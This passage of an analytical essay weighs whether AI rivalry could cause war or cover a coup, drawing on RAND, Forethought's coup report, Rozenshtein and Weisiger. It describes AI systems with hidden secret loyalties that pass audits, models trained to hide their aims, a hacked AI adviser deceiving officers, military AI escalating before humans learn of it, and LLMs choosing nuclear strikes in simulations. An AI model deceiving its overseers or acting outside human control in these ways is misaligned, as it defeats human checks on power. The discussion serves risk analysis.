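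This is a reasonably good answer to the objection that only nuclear weapons would work. It is a weaker answer to the problem of intelligence-gathering, because a state that cannot tell how advanced a project is will not know when to sabotage it, however many tools it has. Repeated cyberattacks would also show the defender where its weaknesses were. Mueller adds that a victim may not know who was responsible for a covert attack, which makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for making AI infrastructure resilient instead.

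Sabotage might also become routine instead of remaining a threat. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, both economies grow faster if the two countries cooperate than if they sabotage each other. But whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage.

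Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of the game, and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation starts to look possible only when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to other actors, and AI whose goals differ from those of its developers. These results follow from the payoffs in the games, so they can't show how likely war is. They do suggest that a balance of mutual sabotage would be much less peaceful than its name implies.

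### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman think that fear of a rival's attack should be enough to deter a government from racing to build superintelligence. A government that wants to race must believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that other states know this. But a nuclear-armed rival that knows this has good reason to attack before the project is finished, so the beliefs that motivate the race also make it likely to cause a war.

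They see three ways in which a state could race without much risk of war, and they think that each has a serious flaw.

If the state's rivals do not understand how important superintelligence is, they will not be racing, and the state will have no need to beat them.

The leading side in the race might hide its progress. This would be difficult, because an AI project of this size uses a lot of electricity and many chips, and rivals can watch where the researchers go. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union.

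Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. This requires a very close race in which nobody can spare resources for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem either. Security strict enough to stop spies would keep rivals from stealing the project's results and erasing its lead, but it may leave them no option except force. It would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

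The obvious objection is that nobody would risk nuclear retaliation by attacking the United States over a data centre. Katzke and Futerman respond that a rival might hope to keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons, or at worst a few small nuclear weapons. The American president would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so retaliation would not be certain. If the alternative was permanent insecurity, the rival might take the risk. This is plausible, but the rival would have to be very confident about how the United States would react to the bombing of its most important project.

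If nobody stops the race, the likely endings are that one country comes to dominate the others, people lose control of the AI, or a country that is behind starts a war. In this simple model, the trailing country attacks once it can see that it will lose, so a visible, predictable race is more likely to end in war. This conflicts with Kreps's hope that transparency would ease tensions. Both could be right at different times, because openness helps when the two sides are closer than they think but hurts when one of them is about to win.

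Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could persuade itself to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and so a 10% chance of disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. Since 10% is less than 20%, it goes ahead.

The example leaves out war. If building superintelligence also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 25%, and the United States should hold back. It should also hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was under 10%. Fear of war can therefore be a reason to stop racing, provided governments recognize the risk in time.

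Whether two governments could agree to stop racing depends on their incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the real situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none.

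This requires little trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than about 11%. But if racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than 10 points, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however much the state trusted its rival.

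The disagreement is about how good it would be to win alone. A RAND study described in a December 2025 RAND newsletter found that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country fears that slowing down will give the other a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman value winning at only 2 points because they think the winner would probably face war, an uncontrollable AI, or the end of democracy at home.

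The prospect of unlimited power at home may not deter everyone, and could attract a small group that expected to control the AI. Their country might be in a trust dilemma while the group was in a prisoner's dilemma. The group would then keep racing even if it trusted the other side completely.

Fearon himself raises a more basic doubt about the whole argument. In his paper for the RAND collection, he argues that AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If leaders agree with him, they have much less reason to race for a decisive advantage or to start a war to stop a rival from gaining one. Katzke and Futerman address only people who disagree with him on this point.

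### What simulations add

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues that simulated a crisis over superintelligence. Countries that were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the others. The designers expected such countries to feel justified in attacking if no treaty already protected their independence.

RAND has run exercises in which participants respond to an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, "Two Moonshots", participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would have an advantage urged a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that beliefs about a lasting lead are among the most dangerous. But the organisers wrote the crisis and the participants' advice had no real consequences, so exercises like these are better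 evidence of what people argue about than of how often they would go to war.

Other researchers have put AI models in charge instead of people. In a King's College London study widely reported in February 2026, large language models used nuclear weapons in simulated international crises 95% of the time. This figure is not an estimate of how likely a real government is to do the same, because no real cities are at stake in a simulation and a model's choices may depend heavily on how the researchers describe the situation and which options they offer.

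A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments will not let AI make this decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and an American defence law calls for a human to remain involved. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none that dealt with nuclear decisions. The commentary also argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let a machine overrule it.

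This argument is persuasive about the launch order itself, but a leader might still rely on AI to judge how strong an enemy is or whether an attack is coming. An AI that tends to recommend escalation could do harm even without formal authority. The King's College result is a reason to be careful about AI advice in a crisis, although it has little to do with why the crisis began.

AI Frontiers argues that the greater danger is AI's effect on human judgement. In earlier arms races, a country could be well behind and still feel fairly safe. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700, and it still deters an attack. But leaders seem to think that coming second in AI means losing everything.

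The commentary compares this to the years before 1914, when people believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first. That belief helped cause a war in which the defence proved to have the advantage. New weapons could also leave less time to correct such mistakes. A leader who once had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and decide on a response may have fewer than ten if the attack comes from a manoeuvring hypersonic missile.

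### What a preventive war would leave behind

Fear may be a good explanation of how a war could start, but that does not mean anyone would gain power from the war. Whether anyone would depends heavily on who attacks.

If a trailing state attacks and destroys its rival's AI project, it protects itself from domination but does not gain the means to dominate anyone else, because neither side then has the capability they were fighting over. The attacker's leaders might use the emergency to tighten their control at home, but any serious war would give them that opportunity.

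A failed attack could bring about what the attacker feared. The leading state might have enough data centres left to finish the project, and its government would have a much stronger case for using superintelligence against the country that had bombed it. Voters who had been uneasy about the project might support it, and offers to share the benefits with rivals would be hard to defend. The people running the project would have more power and fewer critics.

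An attack by the leading state is the most direct route to a seizure of power, because success would leave it with advanced AI and no close rival. If it could cripple the other side's AI with a cyberattack, it could secure its monopoly without a large war or many deaths. That would not be a catastrophic conflict, but the resulting concentration of power would be just as dangerous.

Any of these attacks could also escalate into a nuclear war, in which everyone would most likely lose. In the worked example, this is the case where the attacker loses more by fighting than it can expect to win. A ruling group might survive in a shelter, but it would have lost much of the industry and computing power that made its AI valuable.

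The number of people in control also affects whether a war starts. A rival might find a promise not to use superintelligence against it more believable if a legislature, courts and many officials had to agree before anyone could break that promise. If one person could give the order, the promise would depend entirely on that person keeping it, and a successor might not. A leader who takes personal control of a national AI project could therefore frighten other states into attacking, even if the leader has no plan to attack them.

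## The view that a conflict would give cover for a coup at home

A war, or even the fear of one, might be enough to let a leader take control at home. The most detailed argument of this kind comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that coups have always needed many willing helpers, and that advanced AI could do those helpers' work, allowing a few people, or even one, to overthrow the government of an established democracy. They think the biggest risks come from heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies.

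### Why coups need so many people

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though coups have been rare in stable democracies. A coup can succeed without most soldiers taking part. Davidson explained why in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to kill their comrades, so they want to be on the side that wins. The plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and see whether anybody objects. A tenth of the army could succeed even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, because those soldiers would not know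 how the rest felt.

The plotters still need everyone else to go along with them, both during the coup and afterwards. Davidson says a military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed back power. An executive coup takes longer and needs even more cooperation. His main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. A leader attempting this has to fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists, and depends on officials who may refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it. American soldiers would be especially hard to recruit, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

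AI could remove this dependence if it became good enough to replace soldiers, officials and workers. A general strike would not bring down a government whose economy ran without the strikers. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup.

Davidson and his co-authors estimate how large this workforce might be. They expect the biggest AI company to have enough chips by 2030 to do about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American, so together they could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

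About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, so one company's AI would match either a quarter of the world's researchers or 2,500 times as many, depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. The authors favour the upper end. But even 5 million workers would outnumber the nearly 3 million employees of the US federal government. The assumption that AI will match people at all the relevant work is more doubtful, because some of that work requires robots that do not exist yet.

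### How AI could take their place

Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make a coup more likely.

One is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems openly obey one leader. This could happen without anybody planning a coup. The head of state is the lawful commander of the armed forces, and nobody expects today's drones to check whether an order is legal. Davidson told Filan that American law as written might allow an army of robots that obeyed only the president, although he thinks this would violate the spirit of the constitution. Designers who wanted to prevent such an army would have to decide what a robot should do if the president and the courts disagreed about the law, a question that constitutions often leave open.

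AI systems might also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve the army or the public while working for someone else. The head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this. Once AI does most of the company's research, one disloyal generation of systems could build the next with few people watching. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but "AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, describes these deceptions as basic and easy to discover.

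The remaining danger is *exclusive access*, when only a few people can use the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a political campaign, break into computer systems or design weapons, while their opponents had nothing comparable. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and they expect companies to release less to the public as competition intensifies. An intelligence explosion inside a company could then give its leaders a great deal of power before outsiders noticed.

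These dangers reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and a company head could use it to hide a secret loyalty from auditors. But Davidson thinks openly loyal military robots would be enough for a coup by themselves, since a president who commanded them would hardly need a brilliant strategist.

### Four military routes

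The simplest route to a coup is a flawed command structure. Suppose the army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The robots might then follow some illegal orders, including an order to close the legislature, without the head of state having to tamper with anything.

Secret loyalties are a second route to a coup. The army might buy weapons that passed every test but would obey a company's chief executive instead of the government in a crisis. This would be easiest if a single AI project had designed most of the army's systems.

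Plotters could also hack military systems. In one of the report's scenarios, a government has centralised AI development, and only the president and a few senior officials can use its most advanced cyber capabilities. When the legislature opposes him, the president breaks into a wide range of military systems, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. One attack could affect many weapons if a single AI had designed them in a hurry and reused the same software.

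The last route is to build a new force in secret. In the past, a private army needed thousands of recruits and would have attracted attention long before it was strong enough to fight. In the report's scenario, a company has replaced its employees with AI and built robot-run factories on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the factories to make small drones, uses them against key officials and declares himself head of state. This route does not require the existing army to have automated anything, but it requires extraordinarily fast industrial growth and a government that waits too long to act.

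Singh's logic might still apply to an automated army. Davidson suggests that 10% of the systems could be enough for a coup if they were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Whether the 90% would do nothing depends on their design. Human soldiers hesitate because they are unsure what other soldiers will do, but a robot could have instructions to defend the legislature whatever the others did. A coup would be easier if the army had made most of its weapons passive in a crisis, perhaps as a safety measure.

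### What a conflict adds

A conflict could help plotters in four ways, and the most important is probably that it makes armies hurry. An army that would normally spend years testing a robot might deploy it within months if it feared that an enemy was about to do the same. In the report's example, tensions with a rival are rising, the head of state insists that the new robots obey him, and officials are under great pressure to deploy them. No one clearly settles whether the law comes before his orders.

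Conflict also reduces scrutiny. A legislator who asks awkward questions about a weapons contract in peacetime may keep quiet when the country seems in danger. A head of state with emergency powers could deploy AI throughout the government with little oversight from the legislature or the courts. Pandemics and natural disasters could have the same effect, but they give a leader less reason to automate the army.

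A foreign threat is also the best argument for merging a country's AI companies into one secret national project. Such a project might be harder for foreign spies to penetrate, and it would have less reason to neglect safety to beat domestic competitors. But it would put the most capable AI under the control of a few officials. Independent auditors would struggle to test that AI for secret loyalties, because nobody outside the project would understand the technology as well. The government and the army would both depend on the project for their AI, and no rival company's AI could act as a check on it.

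Finally, conflict provides a pretext. In another of the report's scenarios, tensions with a foreign adversary convince some senior officers that the civilian government will betray the country's security. Most of the army relies on the same AI adviser, and these officers have access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. They hack the adviser so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Radio stations served this purpose in older coups, but the adviser is more effective because officers are used to trusting its judgement.

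A long period of tension between the United States and China could produce the hurry, secrecy and pretext for a coup without any fighting. A large war would increase the pressure to automate, but plotters might still prefer war to remain an imminent threat, because fighting one would also cause them problems. They might need their loyal forces at the front. An army under constant cyberattack would have good reason to fix the weaknesses they hoped to exploit. And a leader who was losing the war might fall from power before the plan was ready.

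### An attack that the leader stages

The leader might not need a real enemy. Davidson and colleagues describe an executive coup in which a head of state cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new government agency. This gives him sole access to a huge AI workforce that is better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. Targeted messages help his party win elections by landslides, and he uses AI to watch the population and selectively prosecute opponents.

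He then has his AI carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure and makes it look like the work of a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Eventually he has so much influence over public opinion and faces so few checks that he can dissolve the legislature and replace it with a body of his own.

In this story, the attack comes after the leader has won the elections and weakened his opponents, so the emergency speeds up a takeover that is well under way. Trying the same trick at the beginning would be much riskier, because independent investigators from intelligence agencies, allied governments and private security firms might work out who was responsible. The leader would need either far better AI than any of them or enough control over them to suppress what they found.

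The blamed country might also respond, since it would know it was innocent and might see the accusation as preparation for an attack. If the leader then retaliated to make the story convincing, he could start a real war that he had not prepared for, against an opponent that might have nuclear weapons. Accusing a weak country would be safer, but it would be harder to persuade the public that a weak country threatened the nation's survival.

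### How a real emergency would widen a president's powers

The coup scenarios involve breaking the law at some point. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who used to work on national security at the Department of Justice, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that an American president could go far toward seizing power without doing so. He thinks AI will produce more emergencies, and that each one will give the president powers that are hard to take back.

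Presidents claim some of these powers directly from Article II of the constitution, which makes the president commander-in-chief, and Congress has granted others by statute. Abraham Lincoln relied on Article II when he blockaded Southern ports and spent money that Congress had not authorised. Franklin Roosevelt used a statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act, to close every bank in the country in 1933. Another, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs, arguing that trade imbalances threatened national security.

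The courts could stop a president from abusing these powers, but they usually defer when he invokes national security. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade, the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and Trump's travel bans.

In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the American power grid, banks or water supply. Within hours, the president invokes Article II, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. AI begins to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next emergency. Congress reacts too slowly, and much of the relevant information is secret. The president's AI might also decide what counts as an emergency.

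He also describes a conflict that starts without the president's involvement. American military AI detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and counterattacks. Within three minutes of the intrusion, it has disabled the other country's air defences and disrupted its military communications. The president learns about this over breakfast, and the leaders of Congress from the news. The example shows how AI could put military action beyond the reach of Congress, but the president isn't in control of it either.

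Rozenshtein says that emergencies used to be rare and temporary, and that AI will make them permanent. But by his own figures, the United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force. Most of them are the legal basis for sanctions, and they have not produced a dictatorship. AI might change how much a president can do with an emergency. Rozenshtein expects AI to apply the president's wishes to decisions throughout the government, including many that no president would have had time to consider. At present, officials can delay orders or quietly resist them, and he thinks this may be part of what protects the country from tyranny.

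Courts have sometimes ruled against presidents in wartime. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, less than two months after he ordered it. In *Hamdi* (2004) and *Boumediene* (2008), it ruled that people detained after the September 11 attacks could challenge their detention. But such rulings work only if the president obeys them. Truman gave the mills back when the Court ruled against him, while a president with a loyal automated army could refuse to comply.

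Emergency powers could let a president lawfully acquire the surveillance systems and loyal robots that an executive coup would need. He would not have seized power until he used them to escape an election or defy the courts. Rozenshtein warns of a constitutional autocracy that arrives "not through a coup, but through code". Such an autocracy might be harder to resist than a coup, because there would be no obvious moment to refuse an order.

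### From one country to the rest of the world

A coup in the country with the most advanced AI could affect everyone, whereas a coup in most other countries would mainly harm the people who live there. The coup's leaders would inherit the country's lead in AI, and Davidson and colleagues think they could use it to gain control over the rest of the world. The United States had the lead in April 2025, and Davidson and colleagues thought China might have it later. A group that took over at home before any war abroad would not have to share the victory with anyone.

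The coup would also make the country more likely to try to dominate others. Davidson told Filan that he does not expect the United States to take complete control of the world if power within it remains divided. Many influential Americans support democracy and trade, and would not want to dominate a country such as Britain. American companies also compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down. A dictator could order them all to charge extortionate prices and ignore everyone who objected to an aggressive foreign policy. Filan added that a person willing to stage a coup is probably more aggressive than most.

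A dictator might gain a lot without fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that whoever is ahead could buy up rare earth minerals, semiconductor materials and good sites for power stations before others realised their value. But this would take time, and other states would be watching a country that had just lost its democracy.

The coup could also damage the lead. Researchers not yet replaced by AI might leave the country or refuse to work. Allies might stop supplying equipment, which would matter a lot to the United States while it relied on Taiwan for its most advanced chips. Nuclear-armed rivals would still have their weapons.

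Davidson thinks that two autocracies, China and Russia, are at very high risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed at least half the process. AI could make those leaders' control permanent. If one of these countries also took the lead in AI, fewer people at home could stop its leader from using AI against other countries.

### What might stop a coup

Armies test what they buy, and they already worry about foreign spies tampering with their weapons. This should make secret loyalties and hacking much harder. Davidson and colleagues reply that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or may not get to see how it trained its models. But Davidson accepts that the objection has some force, because an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems that interact in complicated ways, and it might be impossible for one company's AI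 to control them all secretly. A plot could also fail years later if the company had kept a copy of the model and someone invented a better test.

Testing offers much less protection against a robot army that openly obeys the president, because there is nothing hidden to find. Protection has to come from legislators, judges and officers who object before the military deploys the robots. A conflict helps a would-be dictator most by giving these people a reason to stay silent.

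Another objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. If several companies had similar systems, the legislature could use one to analyse what the president was doing with another. Davidson agrees that even two independent companies would help a lot, because each could check the other's models, and the army could use one company's AI to shut down a robot that the other controlled. This objection works well against a plot that depends on exclusive access to AI, but less well against a president who already controls the robots. Even if AI gave his opponents excellent advice, they could not install their own software on the government's weapons.

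Filan suggested that fear of AI might deter the plotters. A company head who had given an AI a secret loyalty would have to wonder whether it had another that nobody intended. Davidson was not convinced, because he expects deliberate secret loyalties to become possible before an AI can develop and hide its own. A large research effort could teach the AI to pass each test. But he conceded that the plotters would probably have to get their AI into the army faster than they otherwise would, and that a company worried about losing control might not dare to do so.

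The hardest objection to assess is that the necessary AI does not exist. Davidson and colleagues agree that it did not exist in 2025. They cite company leaders who expected human-level AI within about a decade, and a 2023 survey in which researchers' median dates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. They argue for acting early because the danger is serious enough to justify it despite the uncertain timing, and because safeguards have to be in place before the capability arrives.

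Others think that less advanced AI is enough to do harm. Rozenshtein believes that existing tools, or those of the next few years, could produce all the effects he describes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found that democracies also have the features that support authoritarianism, such as large merged databases, integrated civilian and military systems, and gaps in oversight. The systems did not have to be especially accurate or advanced. This is good evidence that AI can help a government watch and intimidate people, but it has little bearing on whether a leader could do without human soldiers, which is the new and most frightening part of the coup argument.

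When Filan asked for a probability, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup required perhaps two unlikely steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or the government might attempt one. The estimate covers coups with and without a foreign conflict, so it isn't the probability that a war would lead to a coup.

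### After Claude Mythos

Part of this argument became less hypothetical in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks and could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, who could use the model to strengthen their defences.

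A model like Mythos reduces how many skilled people plotters would need for a serious cyberattack. That makes the hacking route somewhat more feasible, but hacking an army's weapons gives control of the army only if the weapons can fight without soldiers. Disrupting a power grid or a payment system is much less demanding. Mythos therefore seems most relevant to the staged attack in the executive coup scenario and to the emergencies that Rozenshtein describes, neither of which requires an automated army.

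Project Glasswing could make it harder for a leader to stage an attack on important infrastructure, and for a foreign enemy to carry out a real one, if the companies that run the infrastructure can repair their systems before attackers get similar AI. The project also gives AI developers and infrastructure companies experience of working together, which could help in a political crisis.

But it left a private company to decide who could use a strategically important technology and whose systems deserved protection first. Anthropic had a good reason to restrict the model, since releasing it to everyone would have helped attackers too. Even so, the outcome resembles the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. Governments may decide that their sovereignty depends on access to such models, and anyone planning a coup would have a strong reason to infiltrate or pressure the company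 that controls them. A president could apply that pressure openly during a confrontation with a foreign power, by demanding the model for national defence.

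## The view that war is a poor route to control

Someone who wanted lasting power might do better to avoid war. Sceptics point out that great powers are very hard to defeat, even for an opponent that plans better than any human general. Some think AI could make wars between great powers less likely. Others argue that a group strong enough to win such a war could get what it wanted more easily in peacetime. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong, and they conflict on one point.

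### Why better planning may not be enough

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) makes the most detailed case that such wars are hard to win. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, takes no position on when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it would make decisions better and faster than people do, and asks how much this would change a war.

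Better decisions help less against an enemy who is deliberately unpredictable. Suppose an army can attack along either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker picks a road by tossing a coin, even a perfect reasoner will guard the wrong one half the time. Fearon gives a similar example in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, but he claims only that the attacker's choice is secret until the order goes out. After that, an AI that noticed the first trucks moving might still respond in time.

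Even brilliant plans usually involve a lot of luck. In 1940 Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come and conquered France. But if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent more forces to the Ardennes, they might have encircled the attacking army. Weisiger thinks an AGI could have identified the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. He also expects the first military AGIs to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find. Bad luck and blind spots are serious problems for a small group that plans to take power through a war, because it probably gets only one attempt.

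An army run by AGI would also lose equipment quickly, and could fight only as fast as its factories and supply lines replaced it. Any weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, and firepower is now so heavy that few systems would survive for long. In Ukraine, both sides answered the spread of drones with jamming and simple nets.

Winning the battles may not bring control either. The United States had far more military power than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this, because no message, however well written, makes people act against their core interests. People might resist even harder if they suspected that an enemy's AI was writing what they read.

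*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reaches a similar conclusion from examples that include chess, athletics and finance. Lohn expects AI to provide some decisive advantages, but he thinks that bottlenecks and countermeasures will keep the number small, and that one side's lead in AI may be too slight and brief to provide many.

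According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the American armed forces struck more than 13,000 targets in their war with Iran, and AI helped them combine intelligence, rank targets and plan the strikes. This shows that AI has become part of ordinary military planning, but not whether the war would have gone differently without it.

Weisiger's argument is mainly about wars between equals. He expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and those that fail to adapt, and most countries have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. So a group that controlled a great power might still defeat many weaker states, though it would be much less likely to defeat all of its rivals.

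### RAND's four competitions

A more systematic RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), reaches a similar view. It divides warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence.

The researchers expect AI to favour quantity because it makes cheap uncrewed weapons more capable. They use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War that calculates a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 autonomous fighters against 950 simpler drones. If each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and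 the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

The 950 drones would probably also cost less than the 300 better aircraft they would defeat. The researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the better aircraft cost as much as J-20s, the drones would cost as much as about 200 of them.

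This result depends heavily on the drones all fighting at once. If they had to attack in two waves of 475, the fighters would defeat both waves under the same formula and finish with about 200 aircraft. The result also depends on how large an advantage in quality can get. The nine-to-one figure is roughly the advantage Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had over the American P-51 Mustang. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers think this is probably about the best anyone can do against a sophisticated opponent. Aschenbrenner would disagree, since he expects AI to compress decades of military research into a few years. But even a hundredfold advantage in quality would only cancel out a tenfold advantage in numbers, so a state ahead in AI would still need enough factories.

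AI will make it easier to find an enemy by combining information from many sensors, but the researchers expect hiding to improve as well. They imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. ScienceBlog adds that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But a commander may need only a roughly correct picture, so this difficulty protects hidden forces less than it seems to. AI also faces a more basic limit, since it cannot analyse information it does not have.

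The researchers expect armies to keep the present division of command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. AI would help both levels, but units at the front would still have information that headquarters lacked. This is a reason to doubt that one superb AI general could run a whole war from the centre. Power could still be concentrated, however, because the local units could be machines that were all loyal to the same person.

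Cyber conflict is harder to judge. Attackers today have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could reduce this advantage in the long run by writing software with fewer weaknesses. But even with such improvements, some attacks will always succeed, according to the study's key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire. An attacker who took over the AI guarding a network might gain access to all of it.

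The long run may also come too late. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, the former US Navy secretary says he thinks the first country to use AI well in cyber operations will have a "significant but perishable" advantage. That country could repair its own systems before anyone attacked them, or hide backdoors in its rivals' systems. Weisiger agrees that cyberwar is where AGI is most likely to outperform people. But he notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try, and that they cannot reliably reach systems that aren't connected to a network.

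Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains why past cyber operations may be a poor guide to future ones. Known operations have mostly had limited effects, and he thinks the main reason is a shortage of highly skilled people, which AI will ease. This is a good reply to the argument from Ukraine but a weaker one to the argument about isolated systems, since having more experts does not connect those systems to a network.

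The RAND researchers warn the United States against counting on an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage". Their findings are about war against a capable and adaptive enemy. A leader who used the same cheap robots against a crowd at home would not face jamming, decoys or a rival air force, so the difficulty of war is a weak objection to the view that AI could help with a coup.

### When leaders believe in an easy victory

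A war can start even if nobody can win it easily, as long as someone believes they can. Weisiger accepts this, and thinks military AI would destabilise politics only if leaders came to believe its effects would be larger and quicker than they really would be. But many influential people already believe something close to this, including some who advise governments on AI.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a recent example of such a mistake. Russian leaders apparently expected to take Kyiv within days, although they faced much the same obstacles that Weisiger describes. AI could make such errors more common. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that military AI does not produce "shock and awe" by itself, but that its speed and opacity make it easier for people to misjudge a situation.

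False confidence explains how a conflict could begin but does not help the attacker win. A group that planned to defeat foreign rivals and then rule them would probably fail, for the reasons the sceptics give. But a leader who only wanted an excuse for emergency powers could be wrong about the war and still benefit. The Russian government introduced severe wartime censorship within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, when it had already failed to win quickly.

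### Whether AI could make war less likely

Kreps has a more hopeful reason to doubt that AI will lead to war. She expects governments to use AGI as a forecasting system that could show leaders where a crisis is heading, whereas most writers imagine a weapon. Her proposal for a fast and fairly open race depends on this expectation.

Kreps starts from the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may be unable to tell whether the new weapons are defensive. They assume the worst and arm too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Eventually, attacking early may look safer than waiting. Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She expects AI to make it worse at first, because rivals' progress is hard to observe.

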